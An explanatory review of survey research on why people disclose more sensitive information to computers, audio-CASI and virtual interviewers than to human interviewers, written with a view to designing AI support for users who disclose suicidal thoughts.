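# Designing AI support that keeps the disclosure advantage of non-human listeners

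## What is the disclosure advantage, and how is it measured?

People often tell a paper form, a recorded voice or a computer things they keep from other people. The disclosure advantage is how much more sensitive information people give when they believe no person is receiving it than when they are telling a person. Survey researchers have studied it for more than half a century, mostly with questions about drug use, drinking, sex and abortion. The method of asking can matter a great deal. When Turner, Ku and colleagues (1998) had a computer play the questions to adolescent males over headphones, reports of some stigmatised behaviours were at least three times as common as on a paper form.

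The effect now matters for AI systems too, because many people tell chatbots about suicidal thoughts that they hide from everyone else. Part of the reason seems to be that no person is listening. When a user describes a plan to die, the natural safety measure is to involve someone, perhaps a reviewer at the company, a relative or the police. But once users expect this, the next person in danger may say less, or nothing. To find out how often that happens, researchers first need to know what people hold back and how to detect it.

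### What makes a question sensitive

*Sensitive questions in surveys* (Tourangeau and Yan, 2007) reviews decades of research on misreporting. It divides sensitivity into three parts, which *Determinants of social desirability bias in sensitive surveys* (Krumpal, 2011) explains in detail.

Some questions are intrusive whatever the answer is, and income is the standard example. In the three years of the German General Social Survey that Krumpal tabulates, between 20.7% and 26.2% of respondents gave no figure for household income, while almost everybody gave their age. Other questions carry a threat of disclosure, meaning that the respondent fears what will happen if the answer reaches an employer, a spouse or a court. A person can have good reason to lie about something without being ashamed of it. A third kind of question is sensitive only when the true answer conflicts with a social norm,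 so a question about shoplifting isn't sensitive for someone who has never done it.

A question about suicidal thoughts can be sensitive in all of these ways at once. It is intrusive for anyone, and answering "yes" may bring shame, worry the person's family or lead to hospitalization. Removing the human listener should reduce the shame, but it does much less to reduce the fear of who will learn the answer and what they will do.

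Social desirability bias is the tendency to shade answers towards what others approve of. It works in both directions. People underreport drug use, and they overreport voting: Blair, Coppock and Moore (2020) note that the earliest American election studies overstated turnout by 10 to 15 percentage points. Krumpal writes the answer that person *i* gives on occasion *t* as a sum:

A*ᵢₜ* = T*ᵢ* + b + e*ᵢₜ*

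Here T is the truth about that person, and e is random error, such as a slip of memory or pressing the wrong key, which averages out to zero. Bias, b, generally shifts answers in one direction, and asking again does not remove it.

The disclosure advantage depends on b being something that a researcher can change. Tourangeau and Yan conclude that it largely is. They read the evidence as showing that misreporting depends mostly on the situation, because respondents edit their answers to avoid embarrassment in front of an interviewer or trouble from third parties. Krumpal describes a rational-choice theory in which bias requires a desire for approval, a perceived lack of privacy and a belief that the choice of answer will change how others react. In this theory the factors multiply, so full privacy alone would eliminate the bias, as would the absence of either other factor. However, some people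 shade their answers to protect their own self-image, and privacy does not remove that motive.

### How an audio-CASI interview works

A survey mode is the way questions are asked and answered, such as a face-to-face interview, a telephone call or a web form. In self-administration, respondents read or hear the questions and enter their answers without an interviewer. Paper forms are an inexpensive way to do this, but people who read poorly either can't use them or have to ask the interviewer for help, which takes away their privacy. Audio computer-assisted self-interviewing, or audio-CASI, avoids this problem by reading the questions aloud.

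*Asking Sensitive Questions* (Tourangeau and Smith, 1996) describes a self-administered computer interview used in a survey of adults aged 18 to 45 in and around Chicago. The interviewer typed an identification number into a laptop, gave brief instructions and handed it to the respondent, who put on earphones. The first few questions were practice, starting with date of birth, which took more key presses than any later question. Each question then appeared alone on the screen while a recording of it played, and the respondent could answer with a key press before the recording finished. A line at the top of the screen explained how to go back or refuse a question. The interviewer stayed nearby throughout, under instructions not to look at the screen, and filled in paperwork while listening for beeps that might mean the respondent was stuck.

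The equipment has varied since. *Audio computer-assisted self-interviewing (ACASI) may avert socially desirable responses about infant feeding*, a study of Kenyan mothers, used a laptop with a separate numeric keypad and questions recorded in Kikuyu and Kiswahili. *Comparison of the ACASI Mode to Other Survey Modes in Sexual Behavior* (Phoo, Lobo and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 20 studies from Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, of which six used touch screens and another six used keypads with coloured or numbered keys. Coloured keys allow people who cannot read at all to answer by following recorded instructions.

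With this arrangement nobody else in the house hears the question, and the interviewer does not learn the answer. The answers are confidential rather than anonymous, since whoever holds them can link them to the respondent but undertakes to limit who sees them. The Chicago survey team could identify its respondents, and when a software fault trapped 79 interviews on the laptops, it went back and interviewed 53 of the same people again. So respondents can be more open with a machine even when the researchers know who they are, provided that they trust the researchers. That trust may have failed in a Russian study mentioned by Phoo and colleagues, where the researchers suspected that the street trade in leaked personal data had made patients wary of the computer. A chatbot with named accounts is in much the same position as the Chicago survey, since the conversation feels private while it lasts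 but the company can trace it afterwards.

### From two groups to one ratio

To measure the effect, researchers randomly assign people to different modes and ask them all the same questions. If people chose their own mode, those with the most to confess might well pick the computer, which would make its effect on disclosure look larger than it is. Tourangeau and Smith assigned each household before anyone had contacted it, and between 55% and 58% of eligible people completed the interview in each mode. (The groups still differed somewhat in education, but adjusting for that did not change the conclusions.) Counting how many people mention suicide to a chatbot does not measure the effect, because nobody knows what the same people would have told a doctor.

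Studies usually summarise the difference as a prevalence ratio, which is the share of people reporting a behaviour in one mode divided by the share reporting it in the other. Suppose 30 of 500 people (6%) report using a drug when they answer by audio-CASI, and 20 of another 500 (4%) report it to an interviewer. The ratio is 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5, so reports are 50% more common without the interviewer. A ratio of 1 would mean the mode made no difference.

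Many papers give an odds ratio instead. The odds are the share who say yes divided by the share who say no. The two kinds of ratio are nearly equal for rare behaviours but differ for common ones, as the figures from Tourangeau and Smith show.

| Behaviour reported | To an interviewer | By audio-CASI | Difference in points | Prevalence ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 4.0% | 6.0% | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
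| Oral sex, past five years | 51.5% | 75.3% | 23.8 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Anal sex, past five years | 4.8% | 20.2% | 15.4 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| Cocaine, past month | 1.9% | 3.3% | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

Reading the 2.9 for oral sex as "nearly three times as many people" would be badly wrong. The table also shows that a large ratio need not mean many extra people, since the ratio for anal sex is much larger than the one for oral sex but the gain in percentage points is smaller. The cocaine ratio is based on about three people in one group and two in the other, so it could easily be due to chance.

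Some studies test the same person in both modes. Half of the 20 studies that Phoo and colleagues reviewed used more than one mode per participant. This design needs fewer participants, but people who guess that their answers will be compared may keep them consistent, which would hide part of the effect.

### Is more reporting truer reporting?

Random assignment makes the truth, T, the same on average in both groups, so the gap between the groups shows how much the bias differs between the two modes, but not how far either mode is from the truth. To treat higher reporting as more accurate reporting, researchers rely on what Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, call the more-is-better assumption, that if people tend to hide a behaviour, the method that yields the higher figure is more valid.

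It is often reasonable to assume that higher reports are more accurate, but not when people exaggerate. Men and women in a closed population must have the same total number of opposite-sex partners, yet men regularly report more. In the Chicago survey, men who answered on a silent computer reported 10% to 46% fewer partners than men who faced an interviewer, depending on the period asked about, and the lower numbers are probably more accurate. Women reported more partners on the computer than to an interviewer.

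The assumption can also fail when nobody is exaggerating. Suppose ten of 100 people have used a drug, but only five admit it in an interview. A new method raises the count to eight. The total would be the same whether the three extra reports came from users who now admitted it or from people who had never used the drug and misread the instructions.

Höglinger and Jann showed that a survey method can produce false confessions as well as true ones. They offered 6,505 online workers a $2 bonus for winning a game. In one version, workers had to roll a six on a virtual die and then report the result, while the software recorded the actual roll. The survey later asked whether they had been honest. One of the methods tested, the crosswise model, protects people by asking only whether their answers to two questions, one sensitive and one harmless, are the same or different. It got more cheaters to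 admit cheating, but it also produced false confessions from honest workers. Studies that compared only the total number of admissions could not have detected the false ones.

Audio-CASI is much simpler to use, so confusion should matter less, but it still occurs. *Interviewing adolescent girls about sexual and reproductive health*, a study of interviewing in a Zambian trial, cites a finding that adolescents in Zimbabwe sometimes answered audio-CASI questions they had not understood, because they were too embarrassed to ask for an explanation.

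Researchers can test the more-is-better assumption by comparing answers with records. In *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys* (2008), Kreuter and colleagues randomly assigned recent graduates to a telephone interviewer, an automated voice or a web form, and checked their answers about academic performance against university records. The web form produced more reports of sensitive information than the interviewer did, and more accurate ones, with the automated voice in between. This is good evidence for the assumption, at least for poor academic performance. According to *Abortion Reporting in the United States*, private paper forms in the 1980s drew more reports of abortion than interviewers had, but the totals still fell well short of outside counts, so a private mode may improve reporting and still miss many cases.

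The other check is biological, and it can also mislead. *Biological Validation of Self-Reported Unprotected Sex and Comparison of Underreporting Over Two* compared what 334 female sex workers in Benin said about unprotected sex with laboratory markers of semen. For the last two days, 25.8% reported unprotected sex and 32.0% tested positive. For the last 14 days, 50.3% reported it and 44.3% tested positive on a second marker, but 21.0% of the women tested positive after reporting none. The totals did not reveal this underreporting because other women reported sex that the test did not detect. Comparing each person's answer with their own test result is therefore more informative than comparing averages.

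The biological evidence on audio-CASI itself is thin and mixed. Phoo and colleagues found five comparisons, all from studies of African women. Three showed no clear difference between audio-CASI and face-to-face interviews, one favoured audio-CASI and one favoured the interviewer. Suicidal thoughts are even harder to verify, because no urine test detects them and most leave no record. Research on them therefore has to rely more heavily on the more-is-better assumption than research on drug use does.

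### Telling is not the same as getting help

Claims about the disclosure advantage can combine outcomes that should be measured separately. Willingness to disclose is whether a person will reveal something at all, which is mainly what the prevalence ratio measures. The amount said is how much they reveal, in topics or in detail; a long message may contain nothing private. Accuracy is whether what they reveal is true. Getting help is whether they get support from someone able to give it. A man might tell a chatbot that he is suicidal, describe his situation accurately and at length, and still not get help.

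Survey researchers seldom had to consider how to help respondents, because they only wanted answers. A support system has to respond when a disclosure suggests danger, and it has two basic ways to do so. Signposting means showing the user a helpline number or other crisis resource. The system tells no one else, and the user has to make the call. Escalation means passing the disclosure, or an alert about it, to another person. This can reach someone who would never have called, but it also means that another person finds out, which the user may have feared.

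## How much more do people report when no interviewer asks?

Across seven studies, a median of about 30% more people admitted to using illicit drugs when they entered the answers themselves than when an interviewer asked. Tourangeau and Yan compared these studies in *Sensitive questions in surveys*, according to Gnambs and Kaspar (2014) in *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes*. So if 10% of people tell an interviewer that they use a drug, about 13% will admit it when they enter the answer themselves. Some experiments found several times as many reports without an interviewer, and a few found fewer.

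### Drugs and sex partners in Chicago

In Tourangeau and Smith's Chicago experiment, for example, 339 adults either answered an interviewer who used a laptop, read the questions on a laptop and entered their own answers, or did the same while also hearing the questions through headphones (audio-CASI).

| Drug use reported | To an interviewer | On a silent computer | By audio-CASI |
|---|---|---|---|
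| Marijuana, ever | 44.8% | 58.0% | 66.3% |
| Marijuana, past year | 16.2% | 16.1% | 26.1% |
| Marijuana, past month | 10.5% | 12.5% | 17.4% |
| Cocaine, ever | 11.3% | 11.4% | 20.4% |
| Cocaine, past year | 1.9% | 2.6% | 5.4% |

Audio-CASI has the highest figure in every row, but with only about 100 people in each group, the modes differed significantly only for lifetime marijuana use. In most rows, the silent computer's figures were little higher than the interviewer's, though they should have been close to audio-CASI's if removing the interviewer were all that mattered. Some of the gap between the silent and audio versions is probably chance, since none of the differences between them was significant for drugs. The interviewers may also have contributed. Audio-CASI needed faster laptops, so in the first round eight interviewers did only audio interviews and their colleagues did the other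 two kinds. Any difference between the two teams, such as in how they introduced the survey, would look like an effect of the sound.

Older experiments on drinking produced results close to the 30% figure. Tourangeau and Smith cite a 1984 survey in which people reported drinking about 35% more alcohol to a computer than to an interviewer, and a 1977 study in which men in treatment reported 30% more to a computer than to medical staff.

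The results for sex partners show more clearly that people were adjusting their answers for the interviewer. Women reported 1.6 to 1.9 times as many partners by audio-CASI as face to face, depending on the period, while men reported about the same number or fewer. Just before these questions, respondents had rated either permissive statements about sex or disapproving ones, for instance that casual sex is unwise and often dangerous. The mode made a large difference after the disapproving statements but little difference after the permissive ones. After the disapproving statements, the gap between men and women also disappeared on the computer. This is what one would expect if people hide things mainly when they have disapproval in mind.

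However, the answer options affected the reported number of partners more than removing the interviewer did. Respondents who chose from answers ranging from 0 to "5 or more" reported an average of 1.4 partners in the past year, while those whose list went up to "100 or more" reported 3.4. Across the three modes, the average varied only from 1.9 to 2.3.

### Does the computer add anything to privacy?

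The best-known large ratios come from a comparison in which neither group had an interviewer. Turner, Ku and colleagues randomly assigned 1,690 respondents in the 1995 National Survey of Adolescent Males to audio-CASI or a self-completed paper form. Reports of sex with another male, injecting drugs and sex with someone who injected drugs were at least three times as common with audio-CASI. The Austin Chronicle's *About AIDS* (1998) gave ratios of about 4 for sex between males, 5.5 for often being drunk or high during sex with a female partner, and 14 for sex with an intravenous drug user. A ratio of 14 means that at most about 7% of the paper group reported the behaviour, so a few more admissions on paper would lower the ratio a lot.

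Some of the boys may have reported less on paper because they had trouble reading the form. Education Week's *Survey Method Unveils More Risky Behavior* (1998) says the researchers raised this problem themselves. A boy who can't follow a question about injecting may well skip it or tick "no". Parents may also have had an effect, since Gnambs and Kaspar describe experiments in which teenagers reported less drinking and marijuana use when a parent was in the room, but only when answering on paper. Either problem with paper forms in family homes could produce the same gap, even if the boys had no special trust in computers.

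Researchers have to vary both the use of a computer and the degree of privacy to separate their effects. Tourangeau, Jobe and colleagues varied both among more than 1,000 women in Chicago, in *Design and Results of the Women's Health Study*. Either an interviewer administered the questionnaire or the woman completed it herself, on paper or on a computer, which made four modes. The researchers also varied whether a nurse or an ordinary interviewer ran the session, whether it took place at the woman's home, and whether the questionnaire opened with medical questions.

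Self-administration had the most consistent effect. Women who entered their own answers reported more sexual partners, more sexually transmitted diseases and more condom use. The computer by itself, the nurses and the medical questions all had little effect on reporting. The team had hoped that a medical setting would make women more candid, as they might be with a doctor.

None of these changes affected how many women said they had ever used drugs, although the smaller Chicago experiment had found a gap of more than 20 points for marijuana. The median of 1.3 across seven studies suggests there is usually some effect on drug reports, but a single survey can miss it even with a thousand respondents.

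Gnambs and Kaspar provide the most thorough estimate of the effect of using a computer instead of paper. They combined 460 comparisons between paper and computer questionnaires that respondents filled in themselves, from 48 samples with about 125,000 people. The pooled ratio of computer to paper reporting was 1.19 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.28). They call it an odds ratio, but their formula divides one share by the other, which makes it a prevalence ratio. The survey by Turner and colleagues supplied 19 of the 460 comparisons, so its threefold differences are extreme cases in research where the usual difference is small.

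The computer's advantage varied by subject. The ratio was 1.29 for sexual behaviour, 1.17 for alcohol, tobacco and drugs, and 1.14 for delinquency, though the delinquency result was not statistically significant. Within the American samples, the advantage was larger for the most sensitive behaviours, such as using heroin or cocaine, than for smoking or drinking.

Recorded questions made no difference to how much people reported. After adjusting for other features of the surveys, Gnambs and Kaspar predicted a ratio of 1.36 for computer surveys with audio and 1.40 for those without. These predictions are for a particular kind of American survey in 2008, so they should be compared with each other and not with the overall 1.19. Audio might still help people who read poorly, but Gnambs and Kaspar suspect their samples included too few of them to tell.

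Being alone mattered far more. The predicted ratio was 1.61 when people answered alone and 1.18 when other respondents were nearby. *An Evaluation of Computer-Assisted Self-Interviews in a School Setting* describes a 1996 experiment in which 368 adolescents in St. Paul, Minnesota, answered questions about drugs, sex, crime, abuse and self-harm on paper or on a computer. Those using paper reported more of most things, and the computer users who sat very close to other students reported the least. An upright screen in a crowded computer room is easier to read over someone's shoulder than a sheet of paper. A computer therefore seems to help when it gives people more privacy than they would otherwise have, although what they believe about who is listening may matter too.

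The advantage also changed over time. Gnambs and Kaspar's model estimates it at 1.25 in 1995, 1.08 in 2000 and 1.19 in 2005. They suggest that computers at first seemed new and important to respondents, that this impression wore off, and that web surveys later brought some of the effect back. This explanation is a guess, and their most recent data are from 2010.

### Results from Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa

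Two-thirds of those samples were American. Researchers in several African countries have also compared audio-CASI with interviewers, sometimes among people who could be arrested for what they admitted. Their results are much less consistent. Privacy mattered only some of the time, although one would expect it to matter a great deal in these settings.

In *Comparison of Audio Computer Assisted Self-Interview and Face-To-Face Interview Methods*, Adebajo, Obianwu and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned 712 men who have sex with men and 328 men who inject drugs to answer questions by computer or face to face. The study took place in Nigeria, where the law treats both groups as criminals. Among the men who have sex with men, 57% of those using the computer described themselves as homosexual, compared with 29% of those speaking to an interviewer. The share reporting several male partners in the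 past two months was 70% by computer and 54% face to face. But the two methods gave similar figures for unprotected anal sex with a man (42% and 45%) and for ever having had an HIV test.

Among the men who inject drugs, 13% of those questioned by computer said they had shared needles in the past month, compared with 5% of those questioned by an interviewer. But 76% in each group said they had injected that month. The men had joined the study as people who inject drugs, so the interviewer already knew they did and they had little reason to hide it.

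In Kenya, people were less likely to tell a computer than a counsellor about the behaviour that had qualified them for the study. Van der Elst, Okuku and colleagues (2009), in *Is Audio Computer-Assisted Self-Interview (ACASI) Useful in Risk Behaviour Assessment*, questioned 398 people near Mombasa, most of them sex workers, who were joining a group for HIV research. Each person answered the same questions twice on one day, once on a computer and once with a counsellor. The clinic switched the order roughly every six months, which is a weaker design than randomising it for each person.

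| Reported in the past three months | To a counsellor | By audio-CASI |
|---|---|---|
| Injecting drugs (men) | 2.3% | 10.8% |
| Group sex (men) | 13.5% | 21.6% |
| Anal sex (men) | 92.7% | 78.0% |
| Being paid for sex (men) | 71.4% | 64.5% |
| Being paid for sex (women) | 95.7% | 87.1% |
| Paying for sex (women) | 5.8% | 49.3% |

Anal sex and sex work qualified people for the group, which gave members access to health care. Van der Elst and colleagues suspect that some people exaggerated to the counsellor to get in. If so, the lower figures from the computer are more accurate. People may hide things from a human listener, but they may also say whatever they think will get them help.

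The last row of the table is hard to believe. Half of the women told the computer that they had paid someone for sex, while hardly any told the counsellor. Most likely, many of them confused paying with being paid. That would also explain why fewer women reported being paid when they answered by computer. Of the 95 women who used the computer first, 16 said they had not received money for sex, and 15 of them then told the counsellor that they had.

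The researchers also doubted the figure but came to accept it. They held a focus group with 13 women who had given this answer, and the women said that buying sex was common and gave some of them a sense of control. In a separate study of male sex workers from the same population, 68% of their 238 female partners had paid. This is decent evidence that some women in Mombasa buy sex, but it doesn't show that half of female sex workers do. The focus group included only women who had already said yes, and the clients of male sex workers are the women one would expect to pay. Some of the increase is probably real, and much of it probably comes from confusion.

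The Nigerian study has a similar puzzle. Among the men who have sex with men, 53 (16%) told the computer that they had injected drugs in the past year, and only two told an interviewer. Adebajo and colleagues conclude that drug use in this group may be much more common than surveys usually find. But in the same computer group, only 16 men reported using cocaine and eight reported heroin. The others may have injected something else or counted injections at a clinic. An interviewer could have cleared this up with one more question. The paper also says that men who inject drugs were more likely to report an HIV test by computer, but its table shows the opposite, with 36% by computer and 47% face to face.

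Recorded questions did not overcome the literacy problem in the Kenyan study either. Of 519 people who joined the group, 121 did not complete the computer interview, and 72 of these could not read. The team had invited people with basic reading skills, so the results leave out many of the people the audio could in principle have helped most.

A trial in rural South Africa found a much smaller effect. In *The impact of self-interviews on response patterns for sensitive topics*, Harling, Gumede and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 340 adults in KwaZulu-Natal to an interviewer using paper or a tablet, or to a tablet they used themselves, with or without audio. On seven highly sensitive questions, such as those about anal sex and sex in exchange for money or goods, an average of 6.1% said yes when they entered their own answers, compared with 4.2% when an interviewer asked. The self-interview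 rate was about 1.45 times as high, but the difference was less than two percentage points. Across all 15 yes-or-no questions, there was no clear difference.

People who entered their own answers also refused more questions, an average of 6.5% compared with 4.4% for those interviewed. Although privacy made it easier to admit something, refusing was also easier on the tablet because it always displayed the option "Prefer not to answer", which interviewers did not read out.

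Local residents had been answering health surveys every year for over a decade, and some knew that mentioning another partner would bring another set of questions. Harling and colleagues think people may have learned to keep their answers short, which a private screen would not change. Two residents praised the tablet for protecting their information, even though an interviewer had asked them every question and typed in the answers.

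Elsewhere the effect has sometimes gone the other way. Van der Elst and colleagues describe a trial with 445 volunteers in China, India, Peru, Russia and Zimbabwe that found few differences between the answers people gave through audio-CASI and those they gave to an interviewer. The exception was China, where people reported more sexual activity to the interviewer on some questions.

### How accurate are the extra reports?

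In a 2019 presentation, the survey methodologist Frauke Kreuter advised researchers not to choose a survey mode just because it produces higher reporting rates, and these odd results show why. In *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, the study of university graduates, answers given on the web matched university records better than answers given to a telephone interviewer. The researchers could also use the records to check whether different kinds of graduates had dropped out of each group, which can distort a comparison of modes.

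This is the clearest evidence that people are more truthful without an interviewer. But university graduates read well and know what a grade is, so there was little room for the confusion that may have occurred in Mombasa. Poor marks are also not very sensitive information. The study found that people's own records partly determined which questions they considered sensitive, so a question about failing a course might embarrass only those who had failed one.

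The evidence on more serious secrets is mixed. Gnambs and Kaspar cite a study in which answers about risky sex predicted infections better when people gave them through audio-CASI than in interviews. They also cite a study that checked reported drug use against biological tests and found computer answers somewhat more accurate than paper ones. But Harling and colleagues cite two more recent experiments with biological tests that found little difference in accuracy between interviews and self-interviews.

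In a South African trial of a vaginal gel against HIV, which van der Elst and colleagues describe, almost 80% of the women said by audio-CASI that they had given an interviewer false information at least once. Their reasons included politeness, embarrassment and wanting to avoid criticism or win praise. Some people also give untruthful answers on a computer. In *Evaluating audio computer assisted self-interviews in urban south African communities*, Beauclair, Meng and colleagues (2013) asked 798 people in Cape Town at the end of a private computer survey whether they had answered every question truthfully, and about 14% said they had not.

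Beauclair and colleagues also found that men were 3.4 times as likely as women to report more than two partners in the past year. In face-to-face surveys the ratio was 10.6 in Lesotho, 20 in Swaziland and 22 in Zimbabwe. The smaller gap suggests that men boasted less and women concealed less. However, Beauclair's survey covered poor neighbourhoods of one city, while the others covered the whole population of three other countries, where people may really behave differently.

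### Reports of abuse and suicide attempts

The effect looks weakest for the topics closest to suicidal thoughts. Gnambs and Kaspar give no separate ratio for suicide, but they group suicide plans and attempts with physical and sexual abuse in a category called victimisation. Across 56 comparisons from 17 samples in that category, computers produced only 1.07 times as many reports as paper. The confidence interval runs from 0.96 to 1.20, so the computer may have made no difference.

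The ratio compares two private modes, paper and computer, so it doesn't show that people are equally open about suicide whoever is asking. Removing an interviewer could have a larger effect than replacing paper with a screen. Still, it is surprising that computers increased reporting on such painful subjects so little, since their advantage generally grew with the sensitivity of the topic. Sexual abuse was among the most sensitive topics by Gnambs and Kaspar's measure, yet the computer increased reports of it much less than their model predicted.

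Their measure of sensitivity may be part of the problem. It is the number of American school pupils who skipped a question divided by the number who answered yes. By this standard, a suicide plan or attempt is less sensitive than drinking alcohol, which can't be right. A pupil who wants to hide a suicide attempt can answer "no" instead of skipping the question, and the measure would miss that.

Comparisons with an interviewer give mixed results. In Kenya, 8.9% of men told the computer that they had been raped in the past three months, and 3.9% told the counsellor. The difference among women was smaller (6.5% and 4.4%) and could be due to chance. In KwaZulu-Natal, ten people who entered their own answers and seven who spoke to an interviewer said that someone had tried to force them to have sex. Another seven declined to answer on the tablet, while nobody declined to answer an interviewer.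 Some of the seven may have declined so that they didn't have to say "no". In studies from India cited by Beauclair and colleagues, women reported domestic violence and unwanted touching less often by audio-CASI than face to face.

One possible reason is that people who have been hurt want somebody to hear about it. Harling and colleagues note that talking to an interviewer sometimes makes people more willing to reveal very sensitive things. A woman whose husband beats her might benefit from an interviewer's sympathy in a way that a drug user would not. An interviewer could make people either more or less likely to report suicidal thoughts, since a person may be ashamed of them, afraid of what will happen if they tell someone, and badly in need of someone to talk to.

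The people in these studies also differ from many people who tell a chatbot they want to die. Gnambs and Kaspar's samples had a median age of 19 and did not include psychiatric patients with severe mental illness. Gnambs and Kaspar also excluded surveys that linked answers to identifiable people, because earlier research had found that people disclosed more on computers than on paper only when they were anonymous.

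## Does the machine matter, or only the absence of a person?

Whether people believe someone is listening seems to matter most. In an experiment with a virtual interviewer, people were less afraid of being judged when they thought a computer controlled it, even if a person secretly did. But a machine that looks or talks like a person may bring back some of the embarrassment. In ordinary conversation, people seem to tell a machine about as much as they tell a stranger.

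### Three explanations

The simplest explanation for the disclosure advantage is that a computer can't think badly of anyone. Gratch, Lucas and colleagues (2014), in *It's Only a Computer*, distinguish between two ways another person can make someone hold back, by being in the same room and by following the answers as they come. The two usually occur together but can be separated. In one survey method the paper describes, an interviewer reads out each question and the respondent writes the answer on a sheet that goes into a sealed envelope. People answer more honestly this way, although the interviewer is sitting in front of them and someone will eventually open the envelope.

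Another explanation is that computers give people a false sense of privacy. Gratch and colleagues quote Weisband and Kiesler, who reviewed research on computer forms in 1996 and thought answers seemed to "disappear" into the machine. If so, people should reveal more on a computer than on paper, even when neither involves an interviewer. Gnambs and Kaspar found this difference, but it was small on average and larger when people answered alone.

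Other researchers doubt that people respond so differently to machines and humans. According to the Computers Are Social Actors theory, people automatically apply social habits such as politeness to any machine that talks or writes to them. A chatbot might then cause much the same embarrassment as a human listener, especially if it has a face and a name. It might also get people to open up in the same ways a person can. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) cites experiments in which people revealed more about themselves after a computer or chatbot offered something about itself.

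### Software or a puppet?

Gratch and colleagues tested the first of these explanations by changing what people believed about the listener. They recruited 239 adults through Craigslist, and each spoke to the same virtual interviewer, an on-screen animated woman named Ellie. The interview began with easy questions, such as where the person was from, moved on to symptoms such as poor sleep, and ended on something more cheerful. Abrams (2014), in *Virtual humans inspire patients to open up, USC study suggests*, reports that it also included questions like "What's something you feel guilty about?" Ellie nodded and offered sympathy between questions.

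The researchers told some participants, chosen at random, that artificial intelligence ran the character. They told the others that it was like a puppet, and that a colleague in another room could see and hear them. Whichever explanation they were given, some participants talked to software, while for others a hidden operator decided when the character would nod, sympathise or ask a follow-up question. The operators used the same set of lines as the software, and they weren't supposed to know what the participant believed. Some people therefore thought they were alone with a computer while a person was listening.

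Afterwards, participants filled in questionnaires. One measured how much they had feared being judged, for example whether they had worried that the interviewer would notice their shortcomings. Another measured impression management, the effort to look better than one is. A third measured how easy they found the system to use.

| Average score | Believed it was a computer | Believed it was a person | Really was software | Really was a person |
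|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of being judged | 16.5 | 18.6 | 18.0 | 17.2 |
| Impression management | 56.3 | 59.8 | 58.4 | 57.7 |
| Ease of use | 72.5 | 68.5 | 67.2 | 73.9 |

People who believed they were talking to a computer were less afraid of being judged and did less to make themselves look good. Whether a person was really in control made no significant difference to either score. Participants found the automated version harder to use than the one with a hidden operator, probably because it made more mistakes, but this didn't make them more guarded.

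These effects are modest. The paper reports a difference of 0.75 standard deviations for fear, but the averages and standard errors in its table imply about 0.4. The difference in impression management was 0.37 standard deviations and only just reached statistical significance.

A bigger weakness is that the analysis covers only 154 of the 239 participants. Gratch and colleagues dropped 21 sessions because the operator had found out what the participant believed, and nine because the software failed, so they must have dropped at least 55 people for giving the wrong answer when asked who had controlled the character. People who didn't accept the story may have been more suspicious than the rest, so removing them after the interview may have made the two groups less comparable.

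The experiment compared two beliefs about one virtual human, and nobody in it talked to a human interviewer face to face. The participants weren't patients either, although Abrams, writing for the University of Southern California, where the team worked, announced that patients were more willing to open up to virtual humans than to real ones. The puppet story also included a stranger watching on a screen, so people may have minded being watched more than the idea of talking to a person. One participant complained about the watching and added, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

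The questionnaires measured only feelings and self-presentation, and people who feel less afraid don't necessarily reveal more. A journal article on the same experiment has some evidence about behaviour. According to *Dr. Gale Lucas's Human-AI Interaction Research Featured in Fast Company* (2025), a summary by the USC Institute for Creative Technologies, human raters judged that people who believed they were talking to a computer were more willing to share openly. These people were also readier to show sadness, as measured by software that analyses facial expressions.

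Even these people were on camera in a research laboratory, and a researcher later studied the recordings, but they thought nobody was watching live. A false sense of privacy from the screen can't explain the result, because both groups sat in front of the same screen. The result also counts against the strongest version of Computers Are Social Actors, since people reacted differently to the same face, voice and lines depending on whether they thought a person was controlling the character.

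### Does a face bring back the embarrassment?

Every participant in that experiment saw a face, so it can't show what effect the face had. *Why do survey respondents disclose more when computers ask the questions?* (Lind et al., 2013) tested the effect of a face in a laboratory with 235 people. Some answered a human interviewer in person, and some used audio-CASI, which has no face. The rest answered one of two animated interviewers, which differed in how much their faces moved. The same person conducted the live interviews, recorded the voice for all the other versions and supplied the facial movements for the animations.

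On ten questions, people answered differently by audio-CASI than to the human interviewer, generally disclosing more by audio-CASI. On most of these questions, they also disclosed more by audio-CASI than to either animated face, even though none of these methods used a human interviewer. Lind and colleagues conclude that audio-CASI works largely because it has no face. They also found some evidence that people's comfort during the interview explains the differences.

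However, their method may exaggerate how much a face reduces disclosure. They looked only at questions on which audio-CASI and the human interviewer had produced different answers, and some of audio-CASI's lead on those questions was probably due to chance. If so, the same chance results would tend to make it look better than the animated interviewers too.

People can also hold back when they can't see the person listening. Chang and Krosnick (2010) had people answer questions either on a computer or to an interviewer over an intercom, and found less social desirability bias on the computer. A recorded voice with no listener doesn't seem to have this effect, since Gnambs and Kaspar found no difference between computer surveys with and without audio.

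Conversational skill may matter as well as appearance. Both are thought to increase social presence, the feeling that another being is there and paying attention. Schuetzler, Giboney and colleagues (2018), in *The influence of conversational agent embodiment and conversational relevance*, asked 165 American students about their drinking. Some students spoke in person to a 34-year-old male interviewer in professional dress. Others filled in an online form or typed to a chatbot, which had an animated face in some sessions but not in others.

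The chatbot made small talk before it got to the real questions. In one version, its replies were relevant. If a student mentioned hiking, for example, it said it had wanted to try hiking for a while and asked when the student had started. In the other version, it asked the same follow-up question whatever the student had typed. After the small talk, the two versions were identical.

| Average answer | To an interviewer | To the chatbot with relevant small talk | To the chatbot with generic small talk | On a form |
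|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinks in a typical week | 3.7 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 5.4 |
| Days drunk in the past month | 1.4 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| Servings of fruit or vegetables yesterday | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Days exercised in the past week | 3.3 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 3.1 |

Students admitted to the least drinking in front of the interviewer. They also admitted to less with the relevant chatbot than with the generic one, although for drinks per week the difference could be due to chance. The listener made no significant difference to what they reported about vegetables and exercise. The face made no significant difference either, but it was a looping animation that didn't react to what students typed.

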